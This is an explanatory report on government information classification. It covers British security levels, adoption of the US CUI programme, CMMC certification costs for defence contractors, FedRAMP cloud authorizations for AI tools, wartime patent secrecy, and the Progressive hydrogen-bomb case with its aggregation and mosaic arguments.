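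The most serious confusion was about OFFICIAL. The new scheme dropped the old Unclassified level for harmless information, so some departments treated OFFICIAL as if it meant unclassified and sent OFFICIAL information freely across the internet and through personal email accounts. Others would send it only between encrypted departmental accounts. A document could therefore lose its protection when it moved from a stricter department to a looser one, even though its label stayed the same.

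Removing Confidential also left a gap in government computer systems. The Cabinet Office had planned to replace 15 separate confidential networks and some other systems with a single secret network across government, called Foxhound, by April 2014, but it was running three years late. In the meantime, departments had no suitable shared system for information too sensitive for ordinary computers, and they kept paying for old systems. The National Audit Office thought this raised the risk of a security compromise.

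The business case for the three levels had estimated savings of £110 million to £150 million a year, based on comparisons with industry. It recommended a more detailed financial case, which the Cabinet Office never made. As a result, nobody could say in 2016 whether the reform had saved anything.

### The labels multiply again

The policy changed little for nine years. The Cabinet Office's May 2018 revision, *Government Security Classifications*, still contained the statement that the scheme "will come into force on 2 April 2014". The Cabinet Office substantially rewrote the policy in June 2023 and updated it in August 2024.

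The rewrite weakened the link between levels and attackers. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) lists state actors and disloyal staff among the threats to OFFICIAL information, so states now appear at all three levels. The levels now depend more on how much harm a compromise would cause, which is closer to the American approach. Compromise of OFFICIAL information should normally cause no more than "moderate" damage, while SECRET is for serious damage and TOP SECRET mostly for exceptionally grave or long-term damage.

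The test for -SENSITIVE changed as well. The marking now covers OFFICIAL information that is not intended for publication and is "of at least some interest" to hostile actors, activists or the media. Staff must use it if a compromise is likely to do moderate damage to the work or reputation of their organisation or the government. This test is clearer than "limited subset", but probably also broader, because most internal arguments about policy are of some interest to journalists and many would embarrass somebody if disclosed.

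The central list of extra labels has grown from three descriptors to six descriptors and five handling instructions, such as RECIPIENTS ONLY and EMBARGOED. If staff use at most one of each, an OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE document can carry 35 combinations of central labels, compared with 4 in 2014. Organisations may also add their own labels. Most of these combinations will be rare, and staff can leave the extra labels off.

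The rules on personal data are an example of how the labels spread. According to an early question-and-answer sheet on the NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Government Security Classifications* page, staff should handle almost all personal information at OFFICIAL "without any caveat or descriptor". In the 2014 policy, the PERSONAL descriptor was for particularly sensitive cases. By 2024 its successor, PERSONAL DATA, could go on any information about an identifiable living person. The 2024 policy lists PERSONAL DATA twice, with different definitions, apparently because nobody deleted the older entry.

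Each label has a sensible purpose. EMBARGOED, for example, shows when a restriction will end, which a level can't do. But whoever adds a label benefits immediately, while the work of learning a longer list is spread over everyone who uses it. Simplifying a scheme once doesn't change this, so the list will tend to grow unless someone has the job of removing labels.

### The American patchwork and its replacement

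US agencies hold a lot of unclassified information that they can't freely publish, such as tax returns, police files and companies' trade secrets. Each agency used to label it its own way, with markings like "For Official Use Only" or "Law Enforcement Sensitive". The same words could mean different things in different agencies, and outsiders often couldn't see the rules. In Executive Order 13556 (Federal Register, 2010), President Obama called this an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" that obstructed authorised sharing.

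The order made the CUI categories the only permitted labels for such information across the executive branch. The National Archives keeps a public registry of well over a hundred categories, and each entry names the law, regulation or government-wide policy that requires or permits the protection. An official can mark a document as CUI only if it fits one of these categories, whereas classification depends on the damage that disclosure could cause.

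Suppose an official at the tax authority writes a memo that quotes a company's return. She finds the registry's category for taxpayer information and sees that the tax laws set their own handling rules, so the memo is "CUI Specified". She puts a CUI banner with the category at the top and names her agency. If the law had required protection without saying how, the memo would have been "CUI Basic" and the standard rules would have applied. Anyone reading the memo needs a lawful government purpose but not a clearance.

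Controls should end once the law no longer requires them. Agencies must give a date or event for ending the controls on all CUI, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-07* (2026). They must also let people who hold the information challenge its status. Ending the controls doesn't by itself permit publication, since other legal grounds for withholding the information may remain.

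The British reform reduced the number of grades of sensitivity. The CUI programme instead gives everyone the same names and baseline rules, but it can't have fewer categories than Congress and the agencies' own regulations call for.

### Adoption by the end of fiscal 2024

The Information Security Oversight Office, which also runs the CUI programme, set deadlines of December 2020 for agencies' policies and December 2021 for physical and computer safeguards. It then asked 15 cabinet departments and 67 other agencies how far they had got by the end of fiscal 2024.

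| Requirement | Deadline | Complete | Pending | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency policy | December 2020 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Physical safeguards | December 2021 | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| Information systems | December 2021 | 41% | 54% | 5% |

Some agencies projected very late finishing dates. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, expected to have its policy at the end of 2029, 19 years after the order. The Interior Department expected to finish its physical safeguards in September 2031. The National Archives, which houses the oversight office, hadn't finished its policy either and aimed for January 2026.

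The headline figures somewhat understate adoption, because they give a small agency such as the Marine Mammal Commission the same weight as the Pentagon. The Pentagon reported completing all three requirements, and 11 of the 15 cabinet departments had finished their policies. Most federal employees therefore probably worked in a department that had at least a policy. But the agencies reported on themselves, and having a policy doesn't prove that staff follow it.

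### Why agencies fell behind

The Information Security Oversight Office blames the pandemic for the first missed deadline, since closures and new working arrangements slowed the writing of policies. That can only be part of the explanation, because the pandemic began more than nine years after the order, and the government had taken until 2016 just to issue the detailed regulation. In its *2019 ISOO Annual Report*, the office was still reporting progress, which it attributed largely to strong leadership by the officials in charge at individual agencies. A programme that depends on such leadership will move slowly wherever the official in charge is weak or busy with something else.

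In June 2022, the White House review of classification also began to consider whether to revise or replace the CUI order. Many agencies paused or slowed their work while they waited in vain for new rules.

Waiting was a reasonable choice for each agency. For example, if the programme cost an agency $10 million and its managers saw a 30 percent chance that a replacement would make the work useless, going ahead would waste $3 million on average. Missing the deadline would lead to little more than an awkward line in an annual report. The White House meant the review to improve the system, but announcing it gave agencies a reason to stop improving the one they had.

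Agencies were also short of money. By the end of fiscal 2024, more than a quarter hadn't begun to acquire the funding and resources they needed. Information systems had the lowest completion rate, probably because computers are especially expensive to bring up to standard.

### The 2026 notices

On September 2, 2026, Thomas, the oversight office's director, cancelled both the 2020 deadlines and the notice about the White House review. His new notice restates what agencies must have, including a named senior official, training, annual self-inspections and a way to handle challenges. All agencies are already "required" to have a programme, so they have no legal reason to wait.

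Withdrawing the notice about the review should help, because it had given agencies reason to think a replacement might be coming. Cancelling the deadlines may hurt. Agencies had missed them by years, and they had lost most of their force, but the new notice doesn't set later deadlines or a penalty for agencies that still have no programme, so an agency that planned to finish in 2029 can keep its plan.

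A second notice limits waivers to three narrow types, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notices 2026-07* (2026). Agencies may waive some marking requirements for material that stays inside the agency and for old material, and they may waive requirements in urgent circumstances. The National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026) reported that the rule that would extend CUI duties to contractors across government was still a proposal in mid-2026.

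### Why Britain switched and the United States stalled

Britain and the United States both had fixed dates, but Britain's helped more because its departments all switched together. In April 2014, they all began using the new levels for new documents, so anyone who wanted to exchange papers with colleagues elsewhere had to learn them. A US agency could keep its old markings until its own policy was ready. Agencies that moved early then had to understand two systems, and gained little until others joined them.

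Central authority explains less than it first seems to. The Cabinet Office could set one scheme for all departments, but the National Audit Office counted at least 12 bodies at the centre of government with a role in protecting information, often with overlapping duties. None of the departments it interviewed understood who did what. The American oversight office can issue binding notices but doesn't control agencies' budgets, a limit that matters much more when a reform costs money.

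The British reform mostly relaxed requirements. A department could adopt OFFICIAL by printing new guidance and, in time, buying cheaper computers. The US CUI programme, by contrast, required agencies to write policies, secure rooms and bring their systems up to a common standard, and some had to do this for information they had barely protected before.

Britain's record supports this explanation. The British government could change labels by a set date, but it was about as slow as the American one when it had to build something. Foxhound had the same target month and the same department behind it as the three levels, but it required new technology and was delayed by years. The Public Services Network, which was meant to connect central and local government, began with stricter entry standards than its predecessor. Many local authorities failed to meet them, and the project team had to relax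 some of the criteria before the last authority joined, six months late.

The number of categories also mattered. A civil servant can learn Britain's three levels in an afternoon. The US has about a hundred categories, too many for anyone to learn, so an agency has to work out which ones its staff will meet and train them on those. Two cases are too few to show how much each cause contributed, especially since the pandemic affected only one of them.

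### Whether officials made better decisions

The best test would be to give the same documents to officials in different departments, before and after a reform, and see whether they agreed more often and restricted fewer harmless items. Neither the British audit nor the American adoption figures include such a test. Maude's complaint about over-marking was plausible, but there is no count of over-marked documents from before 2014 to compare with a later one.

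The British reform automatically removed some needless restriction, because routine papers that would once have been Restricted became OFFICIAL and needed no marking. How much of this lasted depends on how often staff add -SENSITIVE, which no published figure shows. Departments handled OFFICIAL information in contradictory ways in 2016, which suggests that consistency did not improve early on.

The *Information Security Review 2023 Final Report* (Cabinet Office, 2025), a review of serious data breaches, gives some indirect evidence about the opposite error. Cabinet Office officials spent three weeks in September 2023 studying accidental releases of personal data across the public sector, and the government published the report two years later. In the worst recent case, the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom of information request with a spreadsheet that had a separate worksheet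 listing the names and roles of about 10,000 officers and staff. The force believed that dissident republicans had obtained the data. A senior officer put the likely cost at £174 million to £217 million.

Choosing a different level wouldn't have prevented this, because the people who checked the file didn't notice the data in it. The review found similar causes elsewhere: uncontrolled downloads from databases, emails to the wrong person, and hidden data in spreadsheets. In almost every case, staff were acting in good faith. These incidents were chosen because they went wrong, so they can't show how often labels worked, but they do show that a great deal of harm doesn't involve a labelling decision.

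Labels can help prevent some of these mistakes if software acts on them. An email system can refuse to send a marked file outside the organisation, even if the sender mistypes the address. The government recommended such settings to departments in June 2023, alongside its rewritten policy, but didn't require them. Officials later told Parliament that they had implemented 12 of the review's 14 recommendations, according to Civil Service World's *Government warned of need to go 'further and faster' to improve data*.

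In principle, the CUI programme should do more to change decisions, because officials must be able to cite a legal basis for each restriction. In practice, someone who used to mark everything "For Official Use Only" can mark everything "CUI" instead. The Information Security Oversight Office concedes that the programme hasn't yet resolved all the inconsistent marking and needless restriction it was created to fix. Agencies must now report challenges and misuse every year, which may eventually show whether staff are checking the registry or just replacing the old label with the new one.

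## What security levels cost contractors, cloud providers and inventors

The US government spent an estimated $18.39 billion on security classification in fiscal 2017, and private companies spent another $1.49 billion to work with classified information, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*. Companies that handle only unclassified government information also pay to protect it, and the cost may exceed a small supplier's profit on the work. The officials who choose the markings pay almost none of these costs.

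### The government's own bill

Government spending on classification rose by 9 percent in fiscal 2017 and had almost doubled since 2009, according to FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018). Most of the money went on vetting staff, guarding buildings, protecting classified computer systems and managing security programmes, each of which cost billions.

Agencies made about 49 million derivative classification decisions that year, so the average cost was about $375 per decision. Leaving one more email unclassified would save far less than that, because the guards and the secure network cost the same either way. The Federation of American Scientists similarly said of an earlier total of $11.36 billion that some security costs are fixed, but that overclassification probably adds to the marginal cost, the cost of each additional secret. An agency that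 halved its needless secrets would therefore save much less than half its budget, at least until it could close a vault or a network.

Later figures are too erratic to show a trend. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office couldn't tell whether spending had changed or agencies had counted it differently. Agencies have to vet new staff and recheck existing staff every year, so it is hard to believe that spending really fell 80 percent in two years and then tripled.

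The four-year average of about $870 million would be a fair guide if some agencies paid for several years of investigations at once, but it is no better than the yearly figures if they changed what they counted. In its 2017 report, the Information Security Oversight Office recommended giving classification its own line in agency budgets, which would have made spending easier to check. The office also began to reform its data collection and expected the work to take several years.

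### Three levels for defence contractors

Many defence contractors hold CUI, such as technical drawings of military parts. The Pentagon has required them to protect it for about a decade, but it mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently applying the required safeguards. A 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

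The Pentagon established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 and later cut it from five levels to three. Officials choose the level for each contract based on the information the contractor will handle. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the levels in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

| Level | Information that triggers it | Security requirements | Check in the full programme | Check since July 2026 |
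|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | Every three years, by an outside assessor if the CUI is defence-related and otherwise by the company | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | CUI tied to critical programmes | 134 | Level 2 certificate, plus a government assessment every three years | Suspended |

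At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. The Pentagon expected 35 percent of its contractors to need an outside Level 2 assessment and 2 percent to qualify for a Level 2 self-assessment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025).

Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025 and relies on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have made outside assessments widespread a year later, but the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department) suspended it on July 13, 2026. Officials must remove requirements for outside and Level 3 assessments from active solicitations and contracts, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements for CUI, and the government still inspects some contractors.

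The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked industry about the CMMC programme, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In October its task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### What certification costs one small firm

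The Pentagon published its cost estimates with the final rule in the Federal Register (2024). The last row below is the one-time cost of Level 3's extra security measures plus three years of running costs.

| Item | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, one year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2 self-assessment, three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2 outside assessment, three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
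| Level 3 government assessment, three years | $12,802 | $44,445 |
| Level 3 extra security measures, three years | $4.17 million | $33.46 million |

The Pentagon estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment of a small firm would take 126 hours of a director's time and 176 hours of an outside consultant's. The consultant would cost about $45,800, more than the $31,234 for the assessors.

Suppose a machine shop with 20 employees makes an 8 percent profit, or $80,000, on $1 million of defence work a year. Spread over three years, the assessment costs $34,890 a year, or 44 percent of that profit. At that margin, the shop would need about $436,000 of defence work a year to cover the assessment.

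The actual cost may be much higher. The SBA (2026), the federal agency for small business, estimated that total compliance costs can reach $593,800 per certification. That is about $198,000 a year over three years, so the machine shop would lose about $118,000 a year by keeping its defence customers, unless it could raise its prices. The $593,800 is a high-end figure, and part of it is for equipment that would outlast the first certificate.

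The two estimates differ mainly because the Pentagon left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements. It assumed that contractors already met them, since their contracts had long required it. CSIS considers this reasonable and notes that some critics confuse the cost of the assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standard. The machine shop's owner still has to find the money, but if he had been promising security that he didn't provide, his contracts already required him to spend it before certification did.

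The suspension therefore saves small firms much less than $593,800. The SBA estimates that a firm that assesses itself would still spend $388,600 in total, so dropping the outside assessment would save about $205,000. By the Pentagon's estimates, the saving would be about $67,000 over three years. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within government, told the Pentagon that its cost estimates were too low.

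### Why fixed costs favour large firms

The Pentagon expected a larger firm to pay only 13 percent more than a small one for an outside Level 2 assessment. Most of the cost is fixed, because a firm of any size needs someone to write the security plan, gather the evidence and answer the assessors. Other costs, such as software licences and training, rise with the number of users.

If F is the fixed cost, n the number of employees and v the cost for each user, the cost per employee is:

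F/n + v

The fixed cost over three years is about $5,230 per employee for the 20-person machine shop and $59 for a 2,000-employee firm paying the larger-firm price. If licences and training add $600 per employee at both firms, the totals are about $5,830 and $660. The small firm then pays almost nine times as much per employee, compared with 89 times as much for the fixed cost alone.

The rule lets a small firm reduce its fixed cost by keeping CUI on a few separate computers and having only those assessed. This works well if two engineers handle all the sensitive drawings, but not if everyone on the shop floor needs them.

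Fixed costs also favour firms that have already paid them. A company bidding for its first defence contract may have to buy equipment and pass an assessment before it knows whether it will win. CSIS suggests ten-year loans for these costs, possibly with forgiveness tied to performance. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants for CMMC work. A loan helps with cash flow but leaves the small firm with the same cost per employee, while a grant shifts some of that cost to taxpayers.

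Officials could also reduce the burden by marking less information as CUI. An official who marks a harmless drawing as CUI to be safe may push a supplier from Level 1 to Level 2, at a cost many times the value of the order. Some large contractors have been similarly overcautious, demanding Level 2 from subcontractors who don't currently need CUI in case they need it later. The subcontractors then pay for a precaution that protects the large contractor.

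### Waiting lists and departures

By late 2025, the 92 approved assessment organisations had 633 certified assessors between them. If 35 percent of the Pentagon's roughly 200,000 contractors needed an assessment every three years, that would be about 23,000 a year. Even if each assessment took only the 120 hours of assessors' time that the Pentagon allowed for a small firm, every assessor would have to work about 4,400 hours a year, more than twice a full-time job.

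The shortage would have been less severe at first if demand had followed the Pentagon's schedule. The Pentagon expected about 2,600 outside assessments in the programme's second year, which would have taken each assessor less than 600 hours. But firms that expected to need a certificate had good reason to book early, and large contractors were already demanding certificates. GAO found that the Pentagon hadn't worked out what to do if there were too few assessors. When the Pentagon suspended Phase 2, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said there weren't enough assessors to meet the November deadline (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*).

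There is little evidence on waiting times. One contractor, IntelliGenesis, said in January that the earliest assessment slot it could get was in March, or October if that was postponed, according to ExecutiveGov. A practice assessment cost $40,000, and a company that failed the real one would have to pay for another.

The SBA says that CMMC pressures caused "many firms to leave or consider leaving" defence work, but it gives no count and doesn't separate the firms that left from those that only considered it. It heard from firms through a hotline for complaints about red tape and a tour of manufacturers, so it probably heard most from those with the biggest problems. Mondaq's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted in the New GAO Report* says that GAO treated departures as a risk.

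In a survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it despite the pause, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. The survey probably missed many of the firms that had given up. A better study would follow small suppliers from before the programme began and compare how often those with and without CUI stopped bidding.

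### Whether certification prevents breaches

Breaches also cost money, and much of the harm from stolen weapons data falls on the government and its soldiers. Suppose a break-in would cost the machine shop $2 million. A $104,670 assessment would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a break-in over three years by 5.2 percentage points. If the break-in would also cost the government $20 million, a cut of about half a point would justify the expense. The shop's owner has no financial reason to count the government's loss, so he will spend too little on security unless the government makes him spend more or pays him to.

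The strongest argument for outside assessment is that contractors who assess their own security can lose work by reporting it honestly. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. These doubts, and the inspector general's finding of violations in ten out of ten cases, suggest that self-assessment is weak evidence of security.

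None of this shows how many break-ins certification prevents. GAO told Congress that the Pentagon expected the rule to cost about $4.0 billion a year, so the rule would need to prevent at least that much harm each year to justify that cost. Researchers could estimate its effect by comparing break-ins at certified firms with those at similar uncertified firms. Firms that certify voluntarily during the pause are probably more careful anyway, which would make certification look more effective than it is, but they may also notice more of their break-ins, which would have the opposite effect.

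A certificate also describes a network only on the day of the assessment, and networks change constantly. Davies wants a programme that depends less on these snapshots. Continuous monitoring might catch more problems, but it would add a running cost that would again be hardest for small firms to spread.

### Cloud services and the AI models officials can use

Cloud companies have their own levels to meet before they can hold government data. Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has given agencies a common security review for cloud services, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole review. Its levels depend on how much harm a security failure would do. The Pentagon adds its own "impact levels" for military data.

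| Scheme | Level | Data or harm covered |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Low | Limited harm |
| FedRAMP | Moderate | Serious harm |
| FedRAMP | High | Severe or catastrophic harm |
| Pentagon | Impact Level 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity information |
| Pentagon | Impact Level 4 | CUI |
| Pentagon | Impact Level 5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems |
| Pentagon | Impact Level 6 | Information classified up to Secret |

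FedRAMP currently lists 156 security controls at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High. In January 2024, Congress's auditors reported that approval cost companies from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million. Approval often took a year or more, and a company usually had to find an agency to sponsor it first.

These levels determine what information an official can enter into an AI model. If a chatbot is approved only for Impact Level 2, a Pentagon employee can use it to polish a press release but can't paste in a contractor's drawing marked CUI. A Secret briefing requires a service approved for Impact Level 6. The approval covers the whole service, including its computers and the staff who run them, so officials can't use the public version of a model for CUI just because a government version is approved.

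Slow reviews matter more for AI than for email because AI models go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, but Microsoft's government cloud service for OpenAI models didn't get FedRAMP High approval until the summer of 2024. If a developer releases a better model every six months, officials who wait 18 months for approval will be three models behind.

The government has since opened faster routes. In March 2025, FedRAMP launched 20x, which replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks and lets companies apply without a sponsor. Later that year, FedRAMP began prioritizing AI assistants for federal workers. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gave its staff a version of Google's Gemini approved for CUI at Impact Level 5.

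Small AI developers can avoid some of the fixed cost by offering their models through a large cloud company that already has approval. They share that cost with the cloud company's other customers, but they depend on a company that may sell a competing model.

### Inventions kept secret in the Second World War

Secrecy can also prevent inventions, a loss that doesn't appear in any budget. The economist Daniel Gross studied this loss in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). During the Second World War, the US patent office put secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, especially in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order blocked the patent and barred the inventor from describing the invention publicly or applying for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

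Gross compared inventions under secrecy orders with similar inventions that had none to see how much later inventors built on each. He also examined whether companies that had received secrecy orders moved their research elsewhere. The comparison is useful because the orders ended at about the same time, for reasons that had little to do with any particular invention.

The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as the government intended. But they also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones, and made it harder to turn the secret inventions into products. Companies shifted their patenting away from fields where they had received orders, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the orders ended.

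Officials kept secret the inventions they thought most useful to an enemy, so the comparison isn't perfect. Some of the secret technology may have lost its market when the war ended, which would make secrecy look more harmful than it was. But important inventions normally attract more imitators than ordinary ones, so the comparison may also understate the harm. The shift in companies' patenting matters more, because it suggests that inventors avoid subjects in which the government might take control of their work.

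The wartime orders may still have been worthwhile, since Gross did not estimate the value of keeping the inventions from the enemy. The United States can still impose secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets inventors seek compensation for their own losses. Inventors who might have built on the secret idea get no compensation, and most never learn it existed.

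## The Progressive case: when public facts add up to a secret

In 1979 the US government asked a court to stop a magazine from printing an article that a freelance writer had based largely on open sources. The case, *United States v. Progressive*, is the best-known American dispute over aggregation, in which individually harmless pieces of information become sensitive when combined.

### The article and the injunction

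The Progressive was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He spent six months working out how a hydrogen bomb functions, partly by visiting weapons plants and interviewing government employees with the Department of Energy's permission. He had no clearance and never had access to classified weapons documents, though somebody may have accidentally told him a secret.

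On February 27, 1979, the department received the article from the editors, who wanted it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

The government claimed that it could restrict even public information if, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", the information threatened immediate and irreparable harm. It also made a different argument, that nobody had ever published the core of the article before. If Morland had worked out something new from public clues, he was closer to an inventor than to a compiler.

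In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren accepted parts of both arguments. He saw ideas in the article that he couldn't find in the public record. He also thought Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant facts and ask the right questions. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, later concluded that the ruling had depended more on how Morland compiled and analysed the information than on any individual piece.

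Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb, which takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, while nobody could undo a nuclear war that publication might contribute to. After offering both sides mediation, he issued a preliminary injunction, the first of its kind in US history as far as he knew.

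If wrongly allowing publication is a million times worse than wrongly banning it, a chance of harm above one in a million is enough to justify secrecy. That may be right for hydrogen bombs, but a judge who reasons this way will rarely find an article about them safe to print.

### Why the government dropped the case

The injunction lasted six months, and more information kept coming out during that time. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed weapons reports on the shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's original bomb laboratory. The government said officials had declassified them by mistake, and Warren ruled that such a mistake didn't put them in the public domain.

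Scientists at another government laboratory complained to a senator that the government's statements in court had tacitly confirmed Morland's design. Until the government sued, readers of his article could only guess whether he was right, because no open source confirmed it.

Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote to another senator explaining how much he had deduced from public sources. He hadn't seen Morland's article, and his design was less accurate. A Madison newspaper printed his letter on September 16, and the government asked to drop the case because an injunction no longer served any purpose. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on October 1, 1979, so no higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. The magazine published the article in November. Even so, in *United States v. Progressive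 Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, Parker (2009) considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent for judges in classification cases.

Hansen's letter is some of the best evidence about how well the secret was hidden. If two amateurs could each work out most of it, a foreign government with trained physicists probably could too. But Hansen wrote after months of publicity about the case, which may have helped him figure out where to look. For years, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded.

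### Knowledge that is restricted from birth

Morland's article fell outside the White House rules for ordinary secrets, because the government didn't own, produce or control it. The government relied instead on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material they need, and on using that material to produce energy. This data is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it or otherwise removed it from the category.

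Under this law, an idea is "born classified" because of its subject, no matter who thought of it, and nobody has to decide that it is secret. A physicist who works out something new about bomb design on her own has created Restricted Data, and she may be breaking the law if she tells someone while having reason to believe that it will help a foreign country. The government told Warren that the article would still be secret even if parts of it were Morland's original work.

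If secrecy began only with an official's decision, a private scientist could publish a dangerous idea before any official had seen it. The rule is meant to prevent this. The Energy Department told the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980 that the rule was as vital as it had been just after the Second World War.

The magazine's lawyers objected that the law covered far too much, including facts anyone could look up, and that ordinary citizens couldn't know which facts were still restricted. The editors had asked the department, and that was how the case began. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for the press, told the committee that the law was also unworkable, because the government can't turn published material back into a secret.

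Warren never ruled explicitly on whether ideas can be born classified. He found only that the law was clear enough, not too broad, and applicable to magazines. His decision is hard to reconcile with an earlier espionage case. Before the United States entered the Second World War, a man named Heine compiled reports on the American aircraft industry from magazines, catalogues, conversations and exhibits at the New York World's Fair, and sent them to Germany. In 1945 an appeals court decided that this was not espionage, because anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have collected the same facts.

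### Compilations of ordinary secrets

Ordinary classification has a narrower rule for collections. Under section 1.7(e) of the White House order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

Suppose a naval base publishes a notice of each food delivery. A foreign navy would learn nothing useful from one notice, but from a year of them it may be able to work out when submarines leave port. The pattern satisfies the rule because no single notice contains it.

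The Federation of American Scientists reported that the US Navy, under an earlier order with the same wording, told its classifiers to consider classification by compilation when updating their guides. The Navy's reason was the large volume of data on its networks. More data means more possible patterns, so this reason for secrecy can apply more often even if nobody creates new secrets.

Some specialists think officials should almost never classify a collection of public facts. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, first published in a journal for classification managers in 1992, argues that a collection of public items can't be secret unless the compiler adds expert judgement or new information, because an adversary can make the same collection. If the collection does reveal a secret, someone made the earlier mistake of not restricting one of the pieces.

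The same chapter uses missile silos to show how hard it is to decide when a collection is large enough to be secret. If the location of one silo is public but the locations of all 500 are secret, nobody can say whether a list of 23 should be secret, or a list of 499. Some guides restrict only a "substantially complete" list, which in effect leaves ordinary staff to make an original classification decision.

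The chapter also argues, less convincingly, that because disclosing one unclassified item does no damage, disclosing any number of them does none either. This assumes that damage simply adds up, but the delivery notices do harm because a reader can learn more from them together than separately.

### The mosaic argument in court

In court, the government usually makes this argument by comparing intelligence work to a mosaic, in which many dull pieces form a picture. Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the idea is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that lawyers usually offer it as an argument. According to the legal forum Just Security, the government has increasingly used it to resist Freedom of Information Act requests since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

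In a case decided in 1982, a reporter asked for the Army's readiness ratings of its 168 major combat units. Army rules treated a single unit's ratings as unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set. A trial judge ordered their release, reasoning that different people could each ask for one unit's ratings. The appeals court reversed the order, relying heavily on sworn statements from three generals. Soon after refusing the reporter, the Army had changed its rules to make a single unit's rating Confidential.

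David E. Pozen accepts that the mosaic theory is basically valid but criticises how agencies use it (*The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, Yale Law Journal, 2005). His main objection is that nobody can disprove the agencies' claims. An agency can say that a harmless page would complete a picture for some foreign analyst, but it can't describe the picture without revealing it, and a judge can't know what the analyst already has. Agencies can therefore use the argument to justify withholding almost anything.

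The number of possible combinations makes this worse. A thousand documents contain 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. No agency can check them all, so an official who claims that some combination is dangerous is usually relying on intuition. Pozen wants judges to examine these claims more strictly. In a closed hearing, for example, a judge could ask the agency what specific inference it fears and what other information an adversary would need to draw it. If the agency couldn't answer, its claim would rest on little more than a general fear of disclosure.

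### How far open sources carry skilled people

The US government once tested whether someone could design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California gave the task to two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The project was named the Nth Country Experiment because officials wondered which country would be the next to get the bomb.

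The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified records, describes how the laboratory tried to avoid helping the physicists by accident. The physicists had to avoid all classified information and could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that committee members couldn't reveal by their expressions that the work was on the right track. They finished in the spring of 1967, after three years instead of the planned one year. The laboratory judged their design credible, and a veteran weapons designer told them the bomb would have worked.

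The experiment is strong evidence that capable people can work out the whole secret even when every individual secret is kept. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because the laboratory chose its researchers strictly, and the three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had computers, salaries and years to spend on the problem. A paper design is still far from a weapon, because producing the nuclear material requires large and expensive plants.

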